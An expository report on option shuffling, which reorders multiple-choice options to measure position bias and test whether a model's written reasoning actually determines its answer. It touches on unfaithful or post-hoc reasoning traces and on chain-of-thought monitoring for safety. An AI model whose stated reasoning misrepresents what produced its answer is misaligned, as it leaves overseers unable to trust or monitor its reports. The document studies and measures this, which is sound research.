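# Option shuffling as a test of whether a model's reasoning follows its answer or the answer's position

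## What is option shuffling, and what is it meant to reveal?

Option shuffling tests a language model by asking it a multiple-choice question, reordering the choices, and asking again to see whether it still picks the same one. The simplest use is to detect answers that depend on a choice's letter or place in the list. A stricter use tests the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The experimenter keeps that reasoning, reorders the choices, and checks whether the model still reaches the same one. Multiple-choice tests remain a common way to compare models, partly because a program can grade them by matching letters, so it matters if a model's score depends on where the right answer is listed.

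### One question in two orders

Take an algebra problem that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used as their sample. Thirty per cent of all Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The answer is 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The original has five choices. Dropping one of the wrong ones leaves four, which an experimenter might print in these two orders:

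| Letter | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 15.6% |
| B | 4.67% | 24% |
| C | 7.2% | 4.67% |
| D | 15.6% | 7.2% |

Every choice has moved down one place, except the last, which has moved to the top. This kind of shuffle is called a cyclic shift. In this report, shuffling always means moving the contents of the choices while keeping the letters in alphabetical order.

A model that does the multiplication and then finds 7.2% in the list answers C the first time and D the second. Its letter should change, because it is following the content. A model that always answers B looks more consistent if only the letters are compared, but it has picked 4.67% and then 24%. A model that guesses will pick the same content twice about one time in four, and the same letter twice about one time in four, so on a single question it can look like either of the others. Telling them apart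 takes many questions, as well as a check on how often the answers change when the options aren't moved, since a guessing model's answers vary anyway.

A model can pass this test with a wrong answer, as long as it chooses the same content after the options are shuffled. For example, a model that misreads 24% of TV owners as 24% of everybody will choose 24% both times, answering A before the shuffle and B after it.

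Each choice in the example has three properties: its option content is what it says (7.2%), its option letter is the label beside it, and its place is its position in the list. Shuffling separates the content from the letter and place, but those two stay paired because B always comes second. The table therefore can't show whether the B-sayer prefers the letter or second place. These preferences could have quite different causes. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model might favour "A" because that token is more common in English than "D", or favour the last choice because it is the most recent thing in the prompt. That study moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but conceded that the method could not determine which cause was responsible.

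This report uses "position bias" for any tendency to choose an option by its letter or place rather than its content, and separates the two causes only where the evidence allows. Usage in the literature varies. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses "position bias" only for a preference for a place, "token bias" for a preference for a letter, and "selection bias" for both together.

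Real models are mixtures of these imaginary ones. Zheng and colleagues gave llama-30B, an early open model, 1,000 exam questions in which each letter was correct 250 times, and it chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Newer models still favor some letters, but less strongly. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, and so on, and compared the scores. When the models answered directly, with no worked examples and no written reasoning, the gap between the best and worst letters was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. For most of the models they tested, the gap was smaller when the model reasoned before answering.

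### The reasoning trace, and why anyone doubts it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. In Lanham and colleagues' sample for the Huhulian question, the model wrote that "24% own at least four TVs" among the 30%, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and answered with the letter beside that figure. Writing a trace often helps. It raised that model's accuracy from 28% to 43% on the set of algebra problems that includes this question.

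A model's chain of thought also reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many people take it for one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where mistakes can do more harm. Safety researchers also want to read these traces to catch a model that is about to do something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends investing in this monitoring but warns that it may be fragile.

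All of this depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. The usual definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks to a human. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge is worse off than with an obviously bad one. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

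Nobody can establish that a trace is faithful by reading it carefully, because a reader who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. This is why researchers are interested in experiments that change something and observe what the model does.

Many of these experiments are motivated by a worry about post-hoc reasoning, where a model settles on an answer and then writes a trace to support it. Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace does not necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first. They cut traces short and asked the model to answer early. The full trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on a set of easy school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

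In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of five small models, recorded just before the reasoning began, to predict the model's eventual answer to a two-option question. The classifier worked very well for nearly every model on three of the four tasks. It worked worst on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most, as one would expect if the models were working out the answer in their written reasoning on that task. They also randomised which content appeared as A or B and mapped each answer back to its content, so that the classifier learned to predict the content rather than the letter.

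A post-hoc trace can still be faithful. A model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally, settle on 7.2%, and then write out that same multiplication. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness don't always occur together in practice. Models tended to give the same answer with and without a trace when they already leaned strongly toward one answer, while unfaithful traces were more common when they leaned weakly.

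### Why order makes a good thing to change

The correct answer to the Huhulian question is 7.2% whatever order the choices appear in, so the order carries no information about which choice is correct. If a model's answer depends on the order, that answer is based at least partly on something other than the question.

The inference behind option shuffling is an instance of a more general one. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the experimenter inserts a word into the model's input. If the prediction changes, the word must have mattered to it, and the experimenter can then check whether the model's explanation mentions the word. For most inserted words, it is debatable whether the prediction should have changed. In one of the paper's examples, "four joyous horses", the word "joyous" does bear faintly on whether the horses are scrawny.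 Shuffling the options is attractive as a test because their order should have no bearing at all on the answer.

Shuffling breaks an option that refers to other options by letter, such as "both B and D are correct" (an example from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, 2022), because the contents it refers to have moved.

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) report that GPT-4 changed its answer to a common-sense question from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when they rearranged three of the five options. They conjecture that position decides the answer when a model is unsure between its top two or three candidates. If they are right, a model can fail the test on a question it has mostly understood. The failure shows that position had some influence, but not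 how much the content helped the model narrow down the options.

By one standard, which Li and colleagues use, a model's score over a whole set of questions should stay about the same whatever the order of the options. A model that guesses at random meets this standard, scoring 25% in every order. A model that always answers B can meet it too. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it scores 25% before a random shuffle and about 25% after. Its score swings between 0 and 100% only when the experimenter puts every correct answer at the same letter, as Li and colleagues did.

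*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026), a study of medical question answering, randomly reassigned the four option texts to the letters. Accuracy changed by less than one point on average, and the study concludes that its models do not depend strongly on fixed positions. On questions about one stomach disorder, the models scored between about 83% and 94%, so they can't have been choosing mainly by letter there. But newly right answers can cancel newly wrong ones in an average, so detecting these changes requires comparing the option text chosen for each question before and after shuffling.

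### Two versions of the test, and three claims

In the re-solve test, the model receives the shuffled question and reasons again from the start, so its second answer comes with a second trace, which may differ from the first.

In the fixed-trace test, the model gets its earlier reasoning trace and the shuffled options, and only has to answer. If the trace arrives at 7.2%, the model should now answer D.

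If a model passes, the modest conclusion is that its answer is stable under reordering. People may also want to conclude that the trace supports the content the model chose or, more ambitiously, that the trace caused the model to choose it. These are separate claims, and the test does not provide equal evidence for them.

Both versions of shuffling directly measure stability, which is whether the model picks the same answer after the options are reordered. Stability depends only on the answers, so a model that writes no reasoning trace can have it, as can the model that misread the problem and picked 24% twice.

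A trace supports the chosen content if its steps lead to that choice, which they don't always do. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, examined a model that answers questions about videos. On one benchmark, they found sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases, and flawed reasoning followed by a right answer in 2.5%. The re-solve test can miss such mismatches, because a model could argue for 24% in both orders, answer 7.2% in both, and pass. The fixed-trace test comes closer to measuring support, because the trace stays the same and the model has to find the trace's conclusion among options that have moved. But the wording of the trace can distort the result. If the trace ends "so the answer is C", and C now labels 4.67%, a model that copies the letter will fail even though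 the arithmetic in the trace still supports 7.2%.

The trace caused the answer if the answer would have been different without it or with a different trace. Shuffling gives only weak evidence of this because it changes the options, not the reasoning. In the fixed-trace test, the model still sees the question and can work out 7.2% again while ignoring the trace. A failure also doesn't show that the trace had no effect, because the model that copied "C" was following the wrong part of its trace very closely.

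A trace that caused the answer may still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues call a trace causal if changing or removing its steps would change the output, and note that such a trace can omit other things that influenced the model. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests which only compare a model's outputs measure self-consistency. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the model might produce its answer and its explanation through largely unrelated internal processes.

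A model can fail the option-shuffling test even when its reasoning trace is faithful, so passing is not a necessary condition for faithfulness. If a model that always answers B wrote "I can't work this out, so I'll say B" before each answer, it would fail the test on every cyclic shift, but its trace would be entirely faithful.

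## How is the test run and scored when the model solves the question afresh?

Each order in the re-solve test requires one complete attempt, including the reasoning, because the model sees neither its earlier answer nor its earlier trace. Most of the experimenter's work is holding everything but the order constant and keeping track of which content is beside which letter.

### Running the test

The experimenter first chooses the option orders, usually with a random-number generator, and records the generator's starting value, or seed, so that others can recreate the shuffles. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that process video and sound, used three shuffles per six-option question and checked that they covered the six positions about evenly.

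The answer key has to change when the options move. In the Huhulian question, shifting the options by one place moves the correct answer, 7.2%, from C to D, so the key must change to D. If the grading program still uses C as the key, it will mark a model wrong for choosing 7.2%.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) numbers the places from 0 to k − 1, where k is the number of options. A cyclic shift by s moves the option at place j to place (j + s) mod k, where "mod k" means that the count restarts at 0 after k − 1. The 7.2% option starts at place 2 (C), and a shift by one moves it to place 3 (D). To find which option the model chose, the experimenter subtracts the shift from the answer's place. If the model answers D after a shift by one, 3 − 1 = 2, so it chose the option that was originally at C.

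The rest of the prompt should stay the same, word for word. Worked examples need particular care because the letters of their answers can bias the model's choice of letter. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, the gap between Qwen3-1.7B's best and worst letters rose from 15.3 points to 56.9.

The experimenter then has to find the model's answer. If the model answers without reasoning, the experimenter can take the letter it gives the highest probability as the next token. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) did this with two small Qwen3 models. If the model reasons, it has to finish its trace first, and then a program must find the chosen letter in the text. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used a small parser for this on questions from the American law-school admission test.

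The experimenter only then maps each letter back to its content and compares the results. In one question, Khan and colleagues asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. They had rounded the smaller model's weights to 4 bits, which saves memory but in this case badly damaged the model. It answered A under all four cyclic shifts, so it chose flashlights and batteries, then hats and sunscreen, then raincoats and umbrellas, then insect spray and jackets.

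### Which orders to try

Four schemes are common. They differ a lot in cost, especially for questions with ten options, which some newer benchmarks use.

| Scheme | Attempts, 4 options | Attempts, 10 options | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order plus one random shuffle | 2 | 2 | Nearly all other orders |
| All k cyclic shifts | 4 | 10 | Orders that give an option new neighbours |
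| Correct answer forced into each place | 4 | 10 | Other arrangements of the wrong options |
| All k! orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Letter and place separately |

A single random shuffle takes little compute but is a weak test on any one question. With k options, it leaves a given option in place one time in k, and with four options it leaves the whole list unchanged one time in 24. The results are meaningful only when averaged over many questions.

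Cyclic shifts are a popular compromise because every option appears in every position exactly once, but they keep the options in the same cyclic order. In the Huhulian example, 4.67% comes right after 24% in every shift except the one where 24% is last and 4.67% is first.

Khan and colleagues ran the four cyclic shifts of each question's options, then reversed the list and ran its four shifts too. Averaging the model's probabilities within each set of four should cancel a plain preference for one letter, because each option appears under each letter once. The two averaged answers still disagreed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, which the first four shifts alone would not have shown. The researchers always took the most probable letter instead of sampling, so random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

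An experimenter who puts the correct answer in each position, as Li and colleagues did, must also decide how to arrange the wrong options. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, shuffled them at random, while *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, kept them in the same relative order. Keeping the order fixed makes runs easier to compare, but it can hide the effects of changing that order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options and shuffled only those that the model had more or less ruled out. The serious candidates kept their letters and positions, yet 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed.

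Forcing the correct answer into a chosen position also requires that the question have a correct answer, which rules out questions about preferences or policy. For questions that do have one, an experimenter who has already run all the cyclic shifts can do this test just by regrouping the existing results because, as Ok and colleagues point out, exactly one shift of each question puts its correct answer at A, one puts it at B, and so on.

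With four options, running all k! orders settles every question about order, but it takes six times as many runs as the cyclic shifts. With ten options it is impractical, because there are more than 3.6 million orders. Even the full set can't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, because the first option is always labelled A, the second B, and so on.

### Scores built on accuracy

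The simplest score is the accuracy change, meaning accuracy after the shuffle minus accuracy before it. Its sign depends partly on the original answer key. In one benchmark that Lin and colleagues used to test audio models, 38.3% of the correct answers were at A and 12.6% at D. A model that favors A gets some questions right because of that key, and it loses this advantage once the shuffle spreads the correct answers evenly. A drop in accuracy may therefore mean that the original score was too high.

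The spread across places is the gap that Li and colleagues reported between the best and worst letters. If A_j is the accuracy when every correct answer sits at letter j, the spread is the largest A_j minus the smallest. It can be large even when the accuracy change is tiny. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* hid the questions and showed the models only the options, to see how much the options alone revealed about the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last place 45.0% of the time and the first place 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% with the correct answer at A and 65.0% with it at D, a spread of 52.8 points. For every model in that test, the average over the four placements was within 2.2 points of the accuracy in the original order.

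A ten-point spread is also a larger relative drop for a weak model than for a strong one, so *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) divides the lowest accuracy by the highest. A model that falls from 90% to 80% gets a ratio of 0.89, and one that falls from 20% to 10% gets 0.5.

An early and much-quoted measurement by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used a harsher score than any of these. They used the correct answers to reorder each question's options, first to make the model score as high as possible and then as low as possible. They called the difference between the two scores the sensitivity gap. On a set of three-option logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the options in their usual order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best, a gap of 13.1 points. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 64.0% in the usual order, 24.6% in the worst and 98.7% in the best. Its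 gap of 74.1 points was the largest in the comparison, and GPT-4's was the smallest.

Later papers quote the range of gaps as either 13–75% or 13–85%. The first version of the paper, from August 2023, gives "approximately 13% to 75%" and covers only GPT-4 and InstructGPT. The 85% figure probably comes from the revised version published in 2024. Both ranges describe a worst case, not how much an ordinary shuffle changes a score. With four options and all 24 orders, a model that guessed at random each time would be right at least once on 99.9% of questions and right every time on almost none, so its gap would be close to 100 points even though it had no preference for any letter or position.

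Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had some evidence for their conjecture that uncertainty was involved. They took the questions where reordering changed the answer and asked the models whether more than one choice could be highly probable. The models answered yes for over 94% of them, but that figure is hard to interpret without the rate for questions where reordering didn't change the answer. They also cut the questions to the two or three choices the model had ranked highest, and accuracy mostly changed little. For GPT-4 on five-option common-sense questions, it was 84.2% with two choices left and 84.3% with all five. So the difficulty lay mostly in choosing between the leading candidates.

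### Level accuracy can hide changed answers

All the scores in the last section except the sensitivity gap compare averages, and an average can stay level while many individual answers change. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past law-school admission tests, once in the original order and once after a single shuffle. Three of the models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Share that changed |
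|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

The small DeepSeek model's accuracy rose by less than a point, while 308 of its answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. These counts are the minimum number of changed answers, because the table leaves out changes from one wrong option to another.

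Ku used McNemar's exact test to see whether the shuffle made a difference. This paired test leaves out questions the model got right both times or wrong both times, and checks whether the rest split evenly, as coin tosses would. A split of 150 to 158 is consistent with chance (p = 0.69).

The near-even splits alone don't support Ku's conclusion that the small models answer at random rather than by position. A model that always answered B would also lose and gain correct answers about equally under a random shuffle, because the shuffle moves some correct answers away from B and others to it. Better evidence is Ku's separate check of how often each model chose each letter, which found no significant bias toward any letter. Some of the changes would probably have happened without any shuffle. When the small DeepSeek model answered these questions five times with the options in the same order,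 it gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of them.

A non-significant result doesn't establish that order has no effect, especially on a short test. On a newer exam of 77 questions, another small model's score rose from 53.2% to 64.9% after the shuffle, but the change was not significant (p = 0.078). Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, then usually runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, to check that the difference lies inside it.

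Ku set the margin at two points either way. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on the longer set. The small model whose score had jumped on the short exam did not pass, although its scores on the longer set were almost identical, at 63.2% and 63.1%. Its answers changed between right and wrong on 259 questions, which leaves the true difference uncertain by roughly 2.5 points either way, more than the margin allows.

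### Same content or same letter?

Two other scores need no answer key because they compare the model's answers to the same question under two option orders. The same-content rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the same content both times, and the same-letter rate is the share on which it picks the same letter. A model that always follows the content has a same-content rate of 100%, and one that always answers B has a same-letter rate of 100%.

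Many papers report a "flip rate", which counts changes in the answer's content, but they define it differently. Khan and colleagues compare orders in pairs, so their flip rate is one minus the same-content rate. Ok and colleagues count a question as flipped if its answer changes anywhere in the full set of cyclic shifts. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a flip rate of 75% by the first definition and 98.4% by the second. The difference is large for real models too. Before any rounding, Khan and colleagues' two models changed their answer between two orders 42% and 28% of the time, but they changed it at least once over eight orders on 77% and 55% of questions.

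A simple model helps to interpret the two rates. It assumes that a language model follows the content on a share p of questions, gives a fixed letter regardless of content on a share b, and guesses evenly among the k options on the remaining share g. The experimenter compares two option orders, with the second drawn at random from all possible orders.

For the same-content rate:

- On the share p, the model always picks the same content.
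- On the share b, it picks the same content only if the shuffle happens to leave the same option at that letter, which has a probability of 1/k.
- On the share g, two guesses land on the same content with a probability of 1/k.

Adding these up gives p + b/k + g/k, which is p + (1 − p)/k.

The same-letter rate is b + (1 − b)/k, by the same reasoning with p and b swapped. When the model picks its fixed letter, the two letters always match. When it follows the content, that content stays at its old letter with probability 1/k. When it guesses, the two guesses match with probability 1/k.

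With four options, a model with p = 0.6, b = 0.2 and g = 0.2 has a same-content rate of 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.70 and a same-letter rate of 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.40. A second model with p = 0.6, b = 0 and g = 0.4 follows the content just as often but guesses on all the other questions. Its same-content rate is also 0.70, but its same-letter rate is 0.25. An experimenter who reported only the same-content rate couldn't tell the model with a fixed letter from the one without.

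The formulas change if the second order is a cyclic shift that moves every option. Content that the model follows can then never stay at the same letter, and a fixed letter can never keep the same content. Only guesses can match by luck, so the same-content rate is p + g/k and the same-letter rate is b + g/k:

| Model | Same content, random shuffle | Same letter, random shuffle | Same content, cyclic shift | Same letter, cyclic shift |
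|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, b = 0.2, g = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| p = 0.6, b = 0, g = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The same-letter rate of 0.25 in the first row is easy to misread. It means the model has no fixed letter if the options were shuffled randomly, but under a cyclic shift it means the model gives a fixed letter on a fifth of the questions. The rates are therefore hard to interpret unless a paper states how the orders were chosen.

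With random shuffles, an experimenter can also solve the formula for p, which gives p = (k × same-content rate − 1) / (k − 1). Khan and colleagues' pairs of orders have the same baseline on average as random shuffles, because each option keeps its place in a quarter of them. Their two models' same-content rates of 58% and 72% therefore correspond to following the content on about 45% and 63% of questions.

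These estimates depend on the assumption that a model either follows the content completely or not at all. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture describes a case in between. For example, a model might always narrow four options to the same two and then pick whichever comes first. Under random shuffles, its same-content rate would be 0.50 and its same-letter rate about 0.39. The formulas would then give p = 0.33 and b = 0.19, even though the model never chooses a content regardless of order or a letter regardless of content. The two shares are therefore best treated as a summary of the rates, not a count of what the model did on each question.

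### Which letters the model chooses

The last common score is the distribution of chosen letters. If every option has appeared in every position equally often, a model that follows the content will choose each letter equally often, even if its answers are wrong. Khan and colleagues measure the departure from an even split by adding up how far each letter's share is from 1/k, where k is the number of options, and halving the total. Again before any rounding, the smaller of their two models scored 0.15 and the larger 0.07. The smaller model would therefore have had to move 15% of its answers to other letters to reach an even split.

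If the correct answers are not spread evenly across the letters, an even split is the wrong comparison. On Lin and colleagues' audio benchmark, a perfect model would choose A 38.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of the answer key, using the sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i), where p_i is the share of the model's answers at letter i and q_i is the share of correct answers there. This p_i is unrelated to the p in the simple model. The score is zero when the two distributions match.

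A model's letter distribution depends on both how often order changes its answer and how strongly the changing answers favour a letter. Ok and colleagues prove that, under balanced orders, one standard measure of unevenness is exactly the product of the two. For example, with four options, a model whose answer changes with order on 40% of questions, and who chooses A for 35% of its answers to those questions, chooses A 29% of the time overall. So does a model whose answer changes on only 10% of questions but is A 65% of the time on them. Letter preferences can also cancel out. A model that always answers A on a quarter of the questions, B on another quarter, and so on has a perfectly even distribution. Under random shuffles, this model and one that only guesses both have a same-content rate of 25%, but its same-letter rate is 100%, compared with 25% for guessing.

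Researchers often test the distribution with a chi-square test, which compares the count for each letter with the count expected from an even split. Unlike McNemar's test, it doesn't pair up the answers to each question. With enough answers, it will detect position preferences too small to matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five actions in international crises, listed in a random order each time. Over 29,580 answers, a Claude model chose each of the five positions between 18.8% and 22.1% of the time. This difference from an even split was highly significant, even after a correction for running 32 such tests.

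The chi-square value for those shares is about 96. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which uses chi-square as a bias score for models that grade text, gives 9.49 as the threshold for significance with five positions. The same shares in 2,000 answers would have produced a value of about 6.5, below that threshold, and the model would have passed as unbiased.

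## What happens when the reasoning is kept and only the options are reordered?

In the re-solve test, the model writes a new trace for each order, so it can reach the same answer through quite different arguments. The fixed-trace test keeps the argument the same and reorders only the options. Huang and colleagues, who found the mismatches described earlier between a video model's reasoning and its answers, built both a test and a training method on this idea.

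### One trace, two lists of options

They worked with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and video as well as text. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a video or image and a multiple-choice question, then writes a trace and an answer.
2. The experimenter shuffles the options.
3. The model receives the same video or image, the shuffled question and its original trace.
4. The model gives a second answer without writing the reasoning again.

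The score is the Option Shuffling Consistency Rate, or OSCR:

OSCR = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(x, q, t) = M(x, S(q), t)]

Here N is the number of questions, x is the video or image, q is the question with its options, t is the trace, and S is the shuffle. M is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If "match" means that the option contents match, OSCR is the same-content rate with the trace held fixed.

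Huang and colleagues also ran a check without shuffling. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each trace was consistent with the tested model's original answer. The CoT and Answer Consistency Rate (CACR) is the share judged consistent. Human experts repeated the check on 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, and their rates were 0.7 to 3.7 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's.

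The researchers compared three versions of the model. The supervised version had learned to imitate written traces. The GRPO version then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the ACRE version through reinforcement learning that also used the shuffle. MMVU, TempCompass and VideoMME are sets of questions about videos.

| Version | Judge's rate, MMVU | OSCR, MMVU | OSCR, TempCompass | OSCR, VideoMME |
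|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 82.3% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 79.7% | 49.8% | 10.4% | 25.6% |
| ACRE | 82.8% | 74.6% | 17.3% | 29.6% |

On MMVU, the supervised model's answers agree with its traces 82.3% of the time but survive a shuffle only 31.4% of the time. The rates can differ this much because the judge checks agreement only in the original order. A model that always copied the letter at the end of its trace would get 100% from the judge and could get zero on the shuffle test.

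If the two scores cover the same MMVU questions, the supervised version must have passed the judge but failed the shuffle on at least 50.9% of them (82.3 minus 31.4). For ACRE the minimum is 8.2%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. From the supervised version to the GRPO version, the judge's rate fell by 2.6 points while OSCR rose by 18.4.

Huang and colleagues blame the supervised model's low scores on traces that end with phrases like "thus the answer is (C)", where the letter no longer matches the intended answer once the options move. This seems right to me as a partial explanation, or at least it is the obvious one.

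They also conclude that post-training makes models lose the ability to find the right answer from a correct trace, but the numbers don't support this. OSCR counts every question, including those with a wrong trace, and the comparison includes no score for the model before post-training.

### What copying the letter would predict

Imagine a model that ignores the reordered options and repeats the letter at the end of its trace. Like a model with a fixed letter, it picks the same content twice with probability 1/k under uniform random shuffles, and never does so if the chosen option always moves. Excluding only the original order gives ((k − 1)! − 1)/(k! − 1), because (k − 1)! orders leave a given option in place and the original is one of them. With four options, the same-content rates are:

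| Rule for the shuffle | Copies the letter | Guesses afresh | Follows the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 24 orders | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Any order but the original | 21.7% | 25% | 100% |
| Chosen option always moves | 0% | 25% | 100% |

All three versions scored below 25% on TempCompass, and the supervised version also scored below 25% on VideoMME. If every order were equally likely, a model that only copied would need 17 options to score as low as 5.9%. Either the shuffle usually moved the chosen option, or something else lowered the scores.

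The paper leaves three details unclear that could explain this. One is which orders S, the option-shuffling function, can produce. This matters even for the more ordinary-looking MMVU scores. If every question had four options and the model either copied the letter or followed the content, uniform shuffles would imply that the supervised version followed the content on about 9% of questions, GRPO on 33% and ACRE on 66%. If the chosen option always moved, the shares would be the reported 31%, 50% and 75%.

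It is also unclear how the program handled outputs in which it could not find an answer. A model given a finished trace and a new list of options may write something unexpected. If the program counted such outputs as disagreements, a low OSCR would partly reflect formatting.

The most serious uncertainty is whether the program compared letters or contents. The notation suggests contents, since it defines the correct answer as a member of the option set. If the program compared letters, the scores would have the opposite meaning, because a model that only copied the letter would get 100%, and a model that always followed the content would get zero whenever that content moved. Reporting the same-letter rate alongside OSCR would resolve most of this uncertainty.

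Models differ widely in how often they copy a stated conclusion. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, edited the trace instead of the options. They added a final line that stated a different answer without arguing for it, then made the model answer immediately. On graduate-level science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the planted answer 76.8% of the time, and QwQ-32B gave it 11.7% of the time. A test that reordered the options but kept the small model's trace, including the letter of its answer, would therefore largely measure copying. Letting the small model write an explanation before it answered cut its rate to 23.1%.

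Xiong and colleagues also tried nearly the reverse of option shuffling. They inserted a step into the trace that restated the options under shifted letters, so that A became B and B became C, and let the model continue. They counted a response as faithful if the model either rejected the relabelling and kept its conclusion, or accepted it and changed its conclusion to match. On the science questions, the best of six models gave faithful responses 46.4% of the time when the step read as ordinary forward reasoning, and 68.8% when it read as the model going back to check its work. Models can evidently lose track of which letter belongs to which content within a single trace, so some failures on the fixed-trace test may come from mixing up the letters.

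### Taking the answer out of the trace

The simplest control for copying is to replace each option letter in the trace with the content it originally labelled. For example, "So the answer is C" becomes "so the answer is 7.2%". The experimenter has to do this throughout the trace, because letters may appear long before the conclusion, as in "B is too small". Deleting the letters is easier, but then a reader can no longer tell which option was too small.

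A model given this edited trace can still pass by finding "7.2%" in the new list, without using the arithmetic. Researchers who study written explanations call a similar problem label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a second model can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this measure, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another, so leakage is normal and doesn't make an explanation bad.

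The method measures how much the explanation improves the simulator's predictions when it also sees the question. It does this separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₁ is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it, averaged over the leaking cases, and LAS₀ is the same difference for the non-leaking cases. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the leaking cases from dominating the score. A fixed-trace experiment could likewise report the same-content rate separately for traces that state their conclusion and traces that don't. *RORA* (2024) goes further by detecting the words that leak the answer and training its evaluator on edited examples so that the evaluator stops relying on those words.

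A stricter control removes the conclusion from the reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a prompt that could be used for having a model reword a mathematical trace, keeping every step but stopping before the final answer. The model may also correct errors in the reasoning without this being noticed.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the answer stated in a reasoning trace matters on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 91.3% when it answered from its own intact traces. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer in those traces cut its score to 73.3%. So the stated answer was decisive on a fair number of problems, but on most problems the model could still reach the correct answer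 from the rest of the trace.

In the same experiments, inserting the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer left accuracy at 91.3%, whereas the small model followed a planted conclusion 76.8% of the time. The difference may be because these traces still contained the true answer, and 123 is an odd conclusion to a calculation that arrives at 70. A wrong option letter looks as plausible as a right one, so the result gives some reassurance about copying in mathematics with open answers, but much less about copying letters.

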